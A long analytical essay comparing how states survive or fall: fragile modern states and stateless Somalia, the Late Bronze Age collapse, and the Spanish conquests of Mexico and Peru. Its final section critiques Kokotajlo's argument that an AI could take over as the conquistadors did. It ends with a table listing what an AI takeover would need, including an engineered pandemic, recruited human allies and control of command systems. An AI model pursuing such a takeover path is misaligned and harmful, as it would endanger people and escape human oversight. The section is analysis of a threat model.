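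Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* fits Jackson and Rosberg's argument less well. It counts both recognised states and "contenders", groups that hold territory without recognition, as Somaliland has. It finds no relation between how strong a state is and whether it dies. According to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the post-1945 norm seems to have lowered the death rate of contenders more than that of recognised states. If recognition were the main protection, the opposite should be true. A possible explanation is that neighbours who respect the recognised borders around a contender also leave the contender alone. It then has to fear only the government it broke away from, which may be too weak to retake it. If so, a general reluctance to conquer protects weak states, and formal recognition matters less than Jackson and Rosberg thought.

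### Why local leaders keep the state

Foreign restraint can explain why neighbours did not carve up weak states, but not why so few groups within those states tried to secede. Englebert and Hummel (2005), in *Let's stick together*, call this Africa's "secessionist deficit". Over the previous forty years, the continent had relatively fewer secessionist conflicts than most other regions, although it had plenty of political violence and many of the conditions that usually go with separatism. Englebert (2005) adds that only Latin America had seen fewer attempts since 1960. Englebert (2009), in *Africa*, estimates that the continent would have had two to five times as much secessionist conflict if it had followed patterns elsewhere.

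Englebert's explanation is that foreign recognition is useful at home. A recognised government can make laws and appoint officials who can give people orders, a power he calls "legal command". The government keeps this power even when it runs out of money, because the power comes from foreign recognition and not from anything the government provides. The president of a bankrupt state can't pay a regional leader much, but can still make him a governor. The governor can then use his office to extract money from the people below him, and police officers, clerks and teachers can do the same with their positions.

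Suppose the governor of a poor border province has a salary of 100 dollars a month, which the national government often fails to pay. His office also lets him issue trading licences and customs stamps, which bring in 2,000 dollars a month in fees and bribes. If he declared independence, he might keep his gunmen, but foreign companies and the customs officers across the border would stop accepting his stamps. He therefore has good reason to remain part of the country, even if the government treats his province badly.

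Englebert criticises Jackson and Rosberg for explaining how states resisted challenges without explaining why there were so few. But the two theories depend on each other. A governor's official stamps are worth so much more than a rebel's only because foreign governments refuse to recognise breakaway states. If recognition were easy to get, the governor could secede and print his own stamps.

The theory is less convincing for people who hold no office. Englebert answers that arbitrary officials create work for fixers, so even some of the state's victims earn a living from it. That is surely true of some people, but a farmer who only pays bribes gains nothing from legal command. He may put up with the state because rebellion is dangerous and unlikely to succeed.

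### Surviving without prospering

A state's survival is weak evidence that its people live well. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty is Rising Fast in Economies Hit by Conflict, Instability* (2025) summarises a study of 39 economies that the Bank classes as fragile or in conflict, including 21 in active conflict. Across the 39, nearly 40 per cent of people lived on less than 3 dollars a day, compared with 6 per cent in developing economies generally. Life expectancy was 64, seven years less than in other developing economies.

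Since 2020, income per person in the fragile group had shrunk by an average of 1.8 per cent a year, while it had grown by 2.9 per cent a year in other developing economies. Over five years, those rates would make the fragile economies about 9 per cent poorer and the others about 15 per cent richer, so the fragile economies would lose about 21 per cent relative to the others. They had also started far behind. Their average income was about 1,500 dollars a person and had barely changed since 2010.

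Slides by Khadan and Selcuk (2025), in *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, show that the World Bank weighted growth in these averages by the size of each economy, so Nigeria and Ukraine count for far more than Burundi. Ukraine is also unusual in the group because its main problem is a foreign invasion. The sample includes only economies that the World Bank classed as fragile in 2025. It leaves out countries that recovered and left the list before then, which makes the group's record look worse.

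The same problem affects the figures on persistence. The World Bank's *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, the page for the full study, reports that nearly three-quarters of these economies had been on the list for over a decade. This describes the countries on the list at one time, not how likely a newly fragile country is to stay fragile that long. If one country is fragile for a whole decade and ten others are fragile for one year each, one after another, the list always has two countries on it. Half of the list is then a chronic case at any time, even though ten of the eleven countries recovered within a year.

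The World Bank's later post *One shock after another*, with data to 2025, tracks 33 fragile economies after the pandemic. Nearly 60 per cent of them still had a lower income per person than in 2019, compared with 18 per cent of other developing economies. After the 2008–09 financial crisis, only about a quarter of fragile economies had not recovered within five years. Nearly 70 per cent of those that had not recovered from the pandemic were in conflict, compared with about 35 per cent of those that had. The economies that had not recovered also had more government debt, about 62 per cent of yearly output compared with 36 per cent. Still, 14 of the 33 had recovered, so a fragile economy doesn't always keep shrinking.

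### Somalia without a government

The Somali state broke down more completely than any of those Jackson and Rosberg described. In January 1991 rebel militias drove the dictator Siad Barre out of the capital, Mogadishu, and then fought one another. The national army, police, courts and central bank stopped working, and so did most public schools and hospitals. War and drought led to a famine that killed perhaps 200,000 people or more. American and UN troops arrived in 1992, and the last of them left in 1995 without restoring a government. But Somalia remained a UN member throughout.

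Other people took over some of the state's work. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, which makes a group of relatives jointly responsible for compensation when one of them kills or injures someone. This gives relatives a reason to restrain a violent man and gives an injured family an alternative to revenge. Traders exported livestock, ran airlines and sold electricity from private generators. Telephone companies competed to offer cheap calls. The Somali shilling stayed in use without a central bank, and businessmen had new notes printed abroad.

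Much of the money came from Somalis overseas. A worker in London could pay cash to a broker, whose partner in Mogadishu paid the worker's family the same day, and the brokers settled up later, often by shipping goods. UN agencies and charities supplied food, vaccines and clinics. These arrangements worked better for services like telephones, where a company can cut off customers who don't pay, than for safe roads or epidemic control, which are hard to charge for. Traders had to hire gunmen or pay militias at roadblocks, and poor families often went without schooling.

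The economist Peter Leeson argued in *Better Off Stateless* (2007) that Somalis were on the whole better off without a government than they had been under Barre. Fourteen of the 18 development indicators he compared had improved between the last years of Barre's rule, 1985–1990, and 2000–2005. Life expectancy had risen from 46 to about 48 years, and infant deaths had fallen from 152 to about 115 per thousand births. More people had telephones and access to a clinic. Access to clean water hadn't changed. Adult literacy, school enrolment and income per person had fallen, though Leeson thought wasteful government spending had inflated the earlier income figure. He didn't claim that Somalis were better off than they would have been under a good government.

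The most serious objection is that he compares 1990 with 2000 and leaves out the years between, which included the famine and the worst of the civil war. The comparison therefore describes the survivors' lives but not what people suffered in those years. The starting point was also very low. By 1988 Barre's forces were bombing the northern city of Hargeisa, and almost any peace would have been better than that.

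A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Mobile phones and vaccines spread through most poor countries in the 1990s, regardless of how they were governed. The averages also include Somaliland, which had a working government, so some of the improvement may be evidence in favor of government. Nobody could collect reliable national statistics after 1991, so small changes, such as a two-year rise in life expectancy, may not be real.

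Leeson does show that the end of a central government need not ruin every part of life, especially when that government was preying on its people. But his figures are much weaker evidence that Somalia did well without one. In 2011 another famine killed about a quarter of a million people. By then the country had an internationally backed government again, but it controlled little of the south, where the Islamist group al-Shabaab was obstructing aid.

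### What the outsiders supplied

Richer, more stable countries helped these states persist. Keeping a state legally alive cost them very little. Other governments recognised Somalia through years when it had no government to receive their aid, because leaving its UN seat in place cost them nothing. Keeping a particular government in power was more expensive. Mobutu needed foreign help to hold his copper province, and Englebert found that about half of African states were receiving aid worth at least a tenth of their yearly output. Even in Ghana and Uganda, which he counts as relative successes, aid paid for more than half of the budget.

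Jackson and Rosberg point out that aid can be less effective when donors respect a government's sovereignty, because they can't make it spend their money well. Jackson and Rosberg conclude that foreigners were partly responsible for the survival of corrupt governments such as Mobutu's in Zaire. In early modern Europe, a ruler as weak as Mobutu might have lost his country to a neighbour. That threat pushed some European rulers to govern more effectively, but millions of people died in the wars, so it isn't obvious that Africans would have been better off under the European system.

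Ordinary people depend on outsiders' wealth more directly. In 2001 the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, then the largest Somali money-transfer company, because it suspected links with terrorism. Families who relied on the company lost access to their money, although Somalia's legal position had not changed. StratNews Global's *World Bank Calls for Support to Conflict Hit Economies Amid US Cuts* reported that the World Bank wants donors to provide cheap loans and debt relief at a time of American cuts. If the richer countries were in serious trouble themselves, aid and remittances would probably shrink just when fragile countries needed them most.

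The norm against conquest could weaken too. In a 2014 interview with E-International Relations, Tanisha Fazal said that she did not expect the norm to last forever, and that Russia's seizure of Crimea was the kind of violation at its edges that put it at risk. She guessed that the West would respond much more strongly if Russia tried to take all of Ukraine. After Russia launched a full invasion in 2022, Western governments sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons and money, and the Ukrainian state survived. But Ukraine also had a large army, which most fragile states do not have.

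## The collapse of the eastern Mediterranean palaces around 1200 BC

Around 1200 BC, several kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean failed within a few decades. The Hittite Empire, which had ruled much of what is now Turkey and fought Egypt for control of Syria, disappeared. So did the palaces of Mycenaean Greece and the rich trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Archaeologists call this the Late Bronze Age collapse, and they disagree about how sudden and violent it was. Like today's fragile states, these kingdoms depended on foreign partners, but today's fragile states can draw on richer countries that are not in trouble themselves.

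### Palaces, scribes and metal

A Mycenaean palace such as Pylos was a storehouse and a government office as well as a royal residence. Its officials gathered wool, grain and oil from the surrounding country and gave out rations and raw materials to weavers, smiths and perfume makers. Scribes kept the accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B, which they used for almost nothing else. The Hittite kings stored grain in silos at their capital, Hattusa, and relied on grain for much of their tax revenue. Egypt's rulers taxed and stored harvests on a much larger scale.

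All of these states needed bronze, which is about nine parts copper to one part tin. The copper came from Cyprus, and the tin from mines in Turkey or as far away as Central Asia. A ship that sank off Uluburun in southern Turkey in about 1300 BC carried both metals, along with raw glass, spices and other goods from at least seven states (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025). The same paper, *Navigating the precipice*, argues that trade in food also let populations outgrow their local harvests. That is more plausible for ports like Ugarit than for Hattusa, because pack animals could not carry grain in bulk across Anatolia.

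### How one failure could cause others

Parts of a system are tightly coupled when they depend on each other so closely that the failure of one quickly brings down others. Suppose a palace gets all its metal through one foreign port, in exchange for cloth made by 500 weavers whom it feeds from its own stores. If raiders burn the port, the palace still has to feed the weavers but can't trade their cloth, and its smiths run out of metal for weapons. A smaller neighbour that relied on the palace's soldiers is then exposed to the same raiders. If the palace had a second port to trade through and three years' metal in store, losing the first port would do economic damage but wouldn't endanger the palace.

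How fast the trouble spreads when trade fails depends on the goods. People without grain starve within months, but smiths can manage without new tin for years by melting down old bronze.

Luke Kemp and the archaeologist Eric Cline describe a real chain of this kind in a chapter on the website of CSER, Kemp's research centre. The loss of key cities disrupted trade and cut state revenue, which led to rebellion, migration and war, and eventually to the loss of more cities.

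*Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, including Cline, 2024) tested the idea with a computer model. The model divided the region into ten parts, such as Egypt, Cyprus and Ugarit, linked by diplomacy and trade. A part failed if it had fewer than two surviving diplomatic partners or less than a third of its original trade links, and its failure then cut its links to the others. Removing any single part brought down at most one other. Removing 27 of the 45 possible pairs caused no further failures, but removing the Hittites and Ugarit together brought down all the other parts. Western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan failed first because they had lost too many diplomatic ties. Greece and Crete followed, then Egypt, and finally Assyria and Babylonia.

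The model shows that a network can survive the loss of any one member and still fall apart when it loses two, but it is much weaker evidence that the Bronze Age network did so. Linkov and colleagues chose the threshold of two diplomatic partners because the network was too robust with one, and with three it collapsed before they had removed any member. Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia also collapse in the model, although they survived in history. Linkov and colleagues reject another pair whose loss destroys the network, the Hittites and Egypt, because Egypt did not really collapse, yet Egypt also collapses in the scenario they favour. They reply that the three regions that fail last in the model are the ones that held up best in history. But the model counts rounds of failure, not years, so we can't use it to estimate whether a cascade would have taken two years or fifty.

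### Several blows at once

In the best-known account of the collapse, *1177 B.C.*, Cline (2021) argues that drought, famine, disease, earthquakes and invaders combined in a "perfect storm". The states of the region had survived most of these before. The Hittites had come through plague, usurpers and long wars with their neighbours. Cline thinks no single disaster would have been enough to cause the collapse, but each made the others worse. A bad harvest, for example, could reduce tax revenue and so weaken the army, as the loss of provinces later did in Rome.

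His title refers to the year when, on one chronology, the pharaoh Ramesses III fought off the Sea Peoples, raiders and migrants of uncertain origin. Another chronology dates the fighting to 1188 BC. Ramesses claimed in an inscription that the Sea Peoples had already destroyed the Hittites. But archaeologists now think that the royal administration emptied the Hittite capital, Hattusa, and left, and that the city burned only later. Evidence of an attack is much stronger at Ugarit, where excavators found dozens of weapons scattered through streets and open spaces.

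Revolts are harder to identify. At Emar, inland from Ugarit, fire destroyed the monumental buildings but not the houses, even those next to a burnt temple. Someone probably chose which buildings to burn, but it could have been a foreign army or the local people.

A combination of causes is also easy to assert, because the region has frequent droughts and earthquakes and its kings were often at war. Almost any fifty-year period would contain some of each. Cline's argument holds only if several of these disasters struck the same places within a few years. To test that, archaeologists need much more precise dates than pottery usually gives them.

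### Three dry years in Anatolia

Tree rings can supply such dates. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) examines juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Of these, 23 samples from about 18 trees cover the year 1200 BC. Junipers of this kind grow narrower rings when late spring and summer are dry, and grain needs rain in the same season. Between 1929 and 2009, the nearest weather station recorded too little rain for a cereal crop in 6.25 per cent of years. The team therefore treated the narrowest 6.25 per cent of the ancient rings as signs of probable harvest failure.

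Three such years came in a row from 1198 to 1196 BC, give or take three years. No other two came in a row between about 1270 and 1135 BC. Farmers in dry country usually stored enough to get through one bad harvest, but two or three together could use up their grain, and landlocked Hattusa couldn't easily import more. Carbon isotopes in wood from four of the trees also show that conditions became drier over several decades, with the dryness peaking at about the same time. The isotopes are a useful second test because they reflect how far a tree closed its leaf pores to save water rather than how much it grew.

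The record is still indirect. No junipers grow around Gordion today, so Manning and colleagues couldn't convert ring widths into rainfall. They infer that the drought also reached Hattusa because modern droughts tend to affect all of central Anatolia. A very dry year can also stunt a tree's growth the following year, so three narrow rings don't necessarily mean three equally dry summers. They acknowledge that they can't establish direct causation, but conclude that the drought contributed to the Hittite collapse, alongside other causes that were probably human.

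Their data support that caution. The record covers seven centuries and contains two other runs of three such years, one of them in about 1494–1492 BC. The Hittite kingdom survived that run and later reached its greatest power. A drought like this was therefore not enough on its own to destroy it, though the later empire may have had more people to feed and less food to spare.

Other regions had different weather. Millek (2020) describes 150 years of gradual cooling and drying in Syria, which affected some areas more than others. Karakaya and Riehl, quoted in *Bronze Age Collapse*, studied ancient plant remains from Syria and found no clear evidence of widespread famine.

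### How many cities burned?

In 1993 the historian Robert Drews published a map of 47 major sites destroyed in what he called "the Catastrophe". Later maps gave the same impression of destruction across the whole region. *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies* (Millek 2023) then checked each claim of destruction against the excavation reports.

Millek (2023) counts 153 destructions at 148 sites that scholars had dated to around 1200 BC. He rejects 94 of them, or 61 per cent. Thirty-three happened at another time or have no secure date: Hazor, in what is now Israel, burned about fifty years too early, and the main destruction at Lachish came about seventy years too late. In 35 cases, scholars had assumed a destruction from very little evidence, such as some ash at Acco that came from a kiln. The other 26 were citation errors. For example, Drews listed Kition on Cyprus as destroyed,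 but cited an article in which the excavator wrote that there was no evidence of violent destruction.

Most of the remaining 59 were small. In Millek's site-by-site list, only eight destructions affected a whole site, 15 affected several buildings and 19 affected one building. He classes the other 17 as partial, and often doubts that they were destructions at all. He gives no cause for 36 of the 59. He attributes two to earthquakes, neither of them in Greece, and only nine to warfare. But those nine include six of the eight that affected a whole site, among them Ugarit, Pylos and Troy.

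Not everyone has accepted these corrections. Two years after the book came out, Galaitsi and colleagues still described severe destruction at Tell Tweini, near Ugarit. Millek's entry for the site mentions ash on some floors, but most of the buildings had not burned when the inhabitants left.

Millek also argues that there is no evidence that the years around 1200 BC were more violent than earlier centuries, when Egyptian and Hittite kings conquered city after city. But he admits that nobody has counted the destructions of those centuries in the same way. Until someone does, we can't say whether the end of the Bronze Age was unusually violent.

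His recheck makes the regional collapse look slower. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026) dates the destructions to between about 1220 and 1170 BC, and adds that many sites in the path of the supposed wave escaped destruction. Some changes took longer. Millek notes in *Destruction and the Fall of Egyptian Hegemony over the Southern Levant* that Egypt may have kept some control over the southern Levant until the reign of Ramesses VI, about sixty years after the Hittite collapse.

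But the recheck is about burnt buildings, and a state can end without its buildings being burnt. The last known Hittite king came to the throne in about 1207 BC, and the Hittites were gone by the time Ramesses III wrote his inscription, at most thirty years later. The central government may have broken down within only a few years, whereas the western Roman state took a century to fall.

### Why some societies came through

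Cline's later book, *After 1177 B.C.*, follows eight societies into the Iron Age. In an excerpt, *Resilience and Rebirth*, Cline (2024) accepts that many of them adapted, but he objects to writers who speak only of "transformation", because the word can hide how much people suffered. The table combines the fate of Ugarit with his verdicts, as summarised in reviews by Science News (*‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*) and The Past (*After 1177 BC*).

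| Society | What it lost | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hittites | The empire and its capital | Small kingdoms in south-eastern Anatolia and northern Syria |
| Ugarit | The whole city | It never recovered |
| Mycenaean Greece | Palaces, Linear B and the office of supreme ruler | Village life, and no writing for about 400 years |
| Egypt | Its possessions in the Levant and much of its trade | A weaker, poorer kingdom |
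| Assyria and Babylonia | People and power, after a delay | Recovery, which took Assyria two centuries and Babylonia longer |
| Phoenicia | Some of its old markets | Control of the main sea routes, and an alphabet that spread with its traders |
| Cyprus | Several harbours, which silted up | New towns and an iron industry |

Some of the winners may have been lucky. Cline credits the Phoenicians with "antifragility", the risk analyst Nassim Taleb's term for growing stronger from disorder. But Millek found no evidence that anyone destroyed the Phoenician ports of Tyre, Sidon and Byblos around 1200 BC, and the attackers who burned Ugarit removed a competitor. We don't know how the Phoenicians would have coped if attackers had burned Tyre instead.

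Drought doesn't explain which societies survived either. *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues, 2013) reports signs of a dry period during the crisis at Hala Sultan Tekke, a harbour town on Cyprus. But Cyprus had copper to sell and ships to bring in food, and inland Hattusa had neither. Egypt relied on the Nile, which is fed by rain in East Africa rather than around the Mediterranean.

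The organisation of each society also mattered. The Hittite kings had placed a branch of their family on the throne of Carchemish, a city on the Euphrates with its own court and army. When the Great King disappeared, Kuzi-Teshub of Carchemish took the title. Kemp and Cline call this structure modular, meaning that its parts could work without the centre. This helped some of them survive the empire's collapse.

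Mycenaean Greece was much less modular. Builders had replaced burnt palace buildings in earlier centuries, so fire alone can't explain why nobody built new palaces after 1200 BC. The palaces employed the scribes and many of the skilled craftsmen, and once the palaces were gone, no one had a use for Linear B. The Phoenician alphabet was easier to learn and useful to any merchant, so it did not depend on palaces in the same way.

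Cline recommends backup systems and enough self-sufficiency to survive the collapse of trading partners, though he concedes that this is common sense. Self-sufficiency doesn't explain his success stories very well, since the Phoenicians and Cypriots lived by trade more than almost anyone. But they had a choice of partners. Phoenician captains who lost their customers in one port could look for others, and in time they found them as far away as Sardinia and Spain. A weaver at Pylos, by contrast, relied on the palace for both work and rations, so she lost both when it burned.

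## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 Spaniards, and two years later the capital of the Aztec Empire surrendered. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor within months. These were the two largest empires in the Americas, and they lost their rulers much faster than Rome lost its western provinces. Historians disagree about how much of the conquest the Spaniards achieved themselves and how much of each society fell with its ruler.

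### Mexico, 1519–1521

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities. The strongest was Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake where Mexico City now stands. Its people, the Mexica, took tribute from several million subjects, most of whom kept their own local lords. Tlaxcala, a confederation of towns to the east, had never submitted, although Aztec territory surrounded it.

Cortés had sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba, so he risked execution if he turned back. His men fought several battles against the Tlaxcalans, who then joined him against Tenochtitlan. In November 1519 the emperor Montezuma let the Spaniards into the city, where they lived in one of his palaces for months. Cortés then left to fight a larger Spanish force that the governor had sent to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the city massacred Mexica nobles at a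 festival, and its people rose against them. Montezuma died during the uprising, though accounts disagree about who killed him. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled the city with heavy losses.

They recovered in Tlaxcala. That autumn smallpox, which had arrived from the Spanish Caribbean, spread through central Mexico and killed Montezuma's successor. Cortés began a siege of Tenochtitlan in May 1521. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on what the conquests might imply for AI, puts Cortés's force at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. On those figures, Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the attackers. The last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered on 13 August.

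### Peru from 1532

The Inca Empire was larger and ran along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to central Chile. In the 1520s the emperor Huayna Capac died, probably in an epidemic, and two of his sons fought a civil war for the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived. Atahualpa agreed to meet the Spaniards in the highland town of Cajamarca and left most of his army outside. The Spaniards ambushed his attendants and took him prisoner.

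Atahualpa kept issuing orders from captivity and paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but Pizarro executed him in 1533. With help from Incas who had opposed Atahualpa, the Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, and made Manco Inca their puppet emperor. In 1536 Manco escaped and besieged the city. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought one another, and a rival faction murdered Pizarro in 1541.

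### The myth of a few Spaniards

The conquistadors described their conquests as the triumph of a few brave men over vast armies, and most European and American historians repeated this account for centuries. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (first published in 2003) argues that this picture is badly wrong. The conquerors included many black Africans and far more indigenous people. The Spaniards among them were free agents hoping to get rich, not royal soldiers. A 2021 Oxford University Press blog article on Tlaxcala adds that people in Mexico have recognised the indigenous contribution for centuries.

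Many historians now agree with him. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests, most of which give indigenous people a leading role. One of these, Stefan Rinke's, treats the siege of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region, who used the Spaniards for their own political ends.

Restall went further in a later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, whose argument the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra summarises in a review of the same title. Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre of nobles at Cholula on the way, to punish that city for deserting their alliance. Only 250 Spaniards, many of them wounded, reached Tenochtitlan, and Restall doubts that so few could have held Montezuma hostage for months in a city full of his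 warriors. In his view, Montezuma kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities that added to his prestige.

The doubts about the hostage story are reasonable, because the story comes largely from Cortés, who wanted to persuade the Spanish king that Montezuma had already handed over his empire. The theory about the zoo is much more speculative. The palace where the Spaniards stayed was near the zoo, but that is weak evidence for why Montezuma let them stay there.

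### Weighing the causes

Steel weapons helped the Spaniards survive their first battles. In a passage from *Seven Myths* reproduced by the blog Far Outliers (2012), Restall gives most of the credit to the sword, which was long enough to reach an enemy who had nothing similar. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of the book, agrees but argues that he underrates guns and horses. Times Higher Education's *No Incas in Hastings* claims that a few dozen horsemen repeatedly defeated thousands of men on foot.

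Guns were probably less important than either, because they took about two minutes to reload, as Kokotajlo points out in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He also notes that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for local cotton armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. According to HistoryNet, however, cotton armour could not reliably stop Spanish projectiles at close range.

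Better weapons were not enough for the Spaniards to hold Tenochtitlan, which they had to flee in June 1520. Their advantage would probably also have shrunk with time. Alan Covey's history of the Inca conquest, which Dyck reviews, gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

Ships were harder to copy. Cortés built 13 sailing boats for the siege, which helped him control the lake and cut off the city's food. Ocean-going ships gave the Spaniards a more lasting advantage, because they could bring in more men and horses after a defeat, and neither empire could attack Spain.

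The effect of smallpox is harder to judge. Most adult Spaniards were probably immune from catching it as children, but it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, so it didn't simply shift the numbers in his favour. It did remove experienced leaders in the middle of a war. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and entered the capital before the epidemic, so disease can't explain those successes. He also lost the city before the epidemic and captured it afterwards, which suggests that disease mattered. But by then he had many more allies, as well as the boats, so we can't isolate the effect of the smallpox.

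The case for indigenous allies is stronger. The Spaniards had nowhere but Tlaxcala to recover in 1520, and they could not have surrounded Tenochtitlan without the other towns that joined them. Each town that changed sides made it safer for the next. Texcoco, one of the three cities that led the empire, also switched. Restall now regrets using the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often took the initiative.

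In Peru the Spaniards carried out the ambush at Cajamarca largely by themselves, and allies mattered mostly afterwards. Thousands of Cañari warriors, from what is now Ecuador, then marched with one of the Spanish armies. Atahualpa had made many enemies while winning the Inca civil war, which helped the Spaniards find such allies. His victory also left him overconfident, which may be why he agreed to meet Pizarro. Smallpox helped to cause the civil war if it killed Huayna Capac, but some scholars doubt that it had reached Peru so early.

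The Inca and the Mexica reacted differently to losing their rulers. Atahualpa's commanders held back from attacking the Spanish while he was a prisoner, probably because they feared for his life and were used to obeying him. The Mexica chose a new emperor after Montezuma, chose another when smallpox killed his successor, and fought on for more than a year. Capturing a ruler works best when his subjects keep obeying him and have no accepted replacement.

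The Spaniards also had experience of conquest. They had already taken the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, whereas Montezuma and Atahualpa had never met Europeans before. Kokotajlo thinks this experience gave the conquerors an edge in diplomacy. But experienced conquistadors often failed. Cortés later led disappointing expeditions to Honduras and California. Pedro de Alvarado, one of his captains in Mexico, tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534. He lost many of his followers in the snow of the Andes, then found that other Spaniards had got there first.

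Restall thinks that disease, disunity among the indigenous peoples and Spanish steel together explain most of the outcome, and that the expeditions would probably have failed if any one had been missing. This is plausible for Mexico, but an explanation of the conquest of Peru should also include Atahualpa's capture, because without it Pizarro's small force might not have survived its first month in the highlands.

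### What the Spaniards did not conquer quickly

When Cuauhtémoc surrendered, the Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico. Texcoco and Tlaxcala were then better placed to dominate the region, according to a second Oxford University Press blog article. By the article's count, campaigns in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years, and indigenous soldiers continued to outnumber the Spaniards they fought alongside. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel Maya first helped the Spaniards and then rebelled twice.

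Manco Inca retreated to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains north-west of Cuzco, and founded a smaller Inca state. It lasted until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca, when the Spaniards captured and executed its last ruler, Túpac Amaru. The last independent Maya kingdom, that of the Itza in northern Guatemala, held out in its island capital until 1697.

Local government survived in places the Spaniards did control. James Lockhart's *The Nahuas after the Conquest* (1992) draws on documents in Nahuatl, the main language of central Mexico. The basic political unit of its speakers, the Nahuas, was the altepetl, a small state with its own lord and territory. Lockhart found that the Spaniards built their tribute system, parishes and town councils on these existing units. Nahua nobles filled the councils, and Nahua clerks kept records in their own language into the eighteenth century.

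The Spaniards had little choice at first but to keep the local lords, because few Spaniards spoke Nahuatl and they needed someone to collect the tribute. A farmer might have paid tribute to the same lord in 1518 and 1530, although by 1530 the lord answered to the Spaniards. In the terms used for Rome, the imperial state ended quickly while local political organisation changed over generations.

### How many people died, and when

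Most of the catastrophic loss of life came after the two emperors had fallen. Estimates of central Mexico's population before the conquest range from about 5 million to the 25 million that Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah proposed. By the early seventeenth century the population had fallen to roughly 1 million, a loss of about 4 million people (80 per cent) on the low estimate or 24 million (96 per cent) on the high one. A few scholars argue for a much smaller decline.

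The smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the people in the areas it reached. Many historians think the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 killed even more. War, hunger, forced labour and forced resettlement made the diseases deadlier. Noble David Cook estimated that the population of what is now Peru fell from about 9 million in 1520 to 600,000 in 1620, a loss of 93 per cent.

These later deaths may help to explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans and Texcocans vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Over the next sixty years the indigenous population collapsed while Spanish settlers kept arriving, so a rebellion that might have succeeded in 1525 would have had much less chance in 1580.

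### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

Kokotajlo argues that a moderate advantage in technology and cunning might be enough for an AI to take over the world, because it was enough for Cortés and Pizarro to conquer Mexico and Peru. They started with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought other Spaniards along the way. He wrote his essay against the view that an AI would need either more power than everyone else combined or technology so advanced that nobody could resist it, and he argues that Cortés and Pizarro had neither.

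Kokotajlo adds a third case because plague and civil war played no part in it. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque tried to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, so a major trade route stayed open to his rivals. Kokotajlo is therefore wrong to say that Albuquerque had completed the plan by that year. His conquests were still remarkable, but holding ports with a fleet's support is much easier than ruling an empire.

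Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease largely explained the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had killed 90 per cent of the population, the region's people would have outnumbered Cortés's force by a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one, which is still an astonishing ratio. Barnett answered that a society losing so many people also loses its ability to organise, so its strength falls by much more than its numbers. Central Mexico did not reach the death toll they were debating until decades after 1521. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped that limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

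He is right that an epidemic alone does not let a small band of foreigners take over a kingdom, since none did so in Europe after the Black Death. But no such band arrived there with unfamiliar weapons and an offer of alliance, so the comparison doesn't show how much disease adds when the other causes are present.

The objection about allies is more serious. If 99 per cent of the army outside Tenochtitlan was indigenous, the city fell to a force about as large as its own. In his later talk, Kokotajlo accepts the point about numbers and makes it part of his theory. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing more allies for the next battle, so a small group can win without ever being stronger than all its opponents at once.

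Whether this rescues the argument depends on who led the coalition. If Cortés did, a few hundred men did take over an empire in two years. If Restall is right, Tlaxcala and its partners won their own war in 1521, and the Spaniards gained control only gradually after that, with the help of epidemics and immigration. The evidence for Mexico fits Restall's version better, but Peru fits Kokotajlo's better, at least for the first year, when 168 men seized an emperor and gave orders through him.

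The conquests of Mexico and Peru are also weaker evidence than they seem. Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow, so the two successes are not independent. Kokotajlo himself guesses that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

For an AI takeover to resemble these conquests closely, each of the causes would need a counterpart.

| What helped the Spaniards | What an AI would need |
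|---|---|
| Steel, horses and ships | Tools that people could not copy or counter in time, and a base that they could not attack |
| Smallpox | Something that disabled people but not machines, such as an engineered pandemic |
| Indigenous allies | People who expected to gain by helping it against their rivals |
| The Inca civil war | A society already split by violence, or a way to split it |
| Capture of the ruler | Control of a leader or a command system that others went on obeying |
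| Earlier conquests | Practice in outwitting people, or enough intelligence to do without it |

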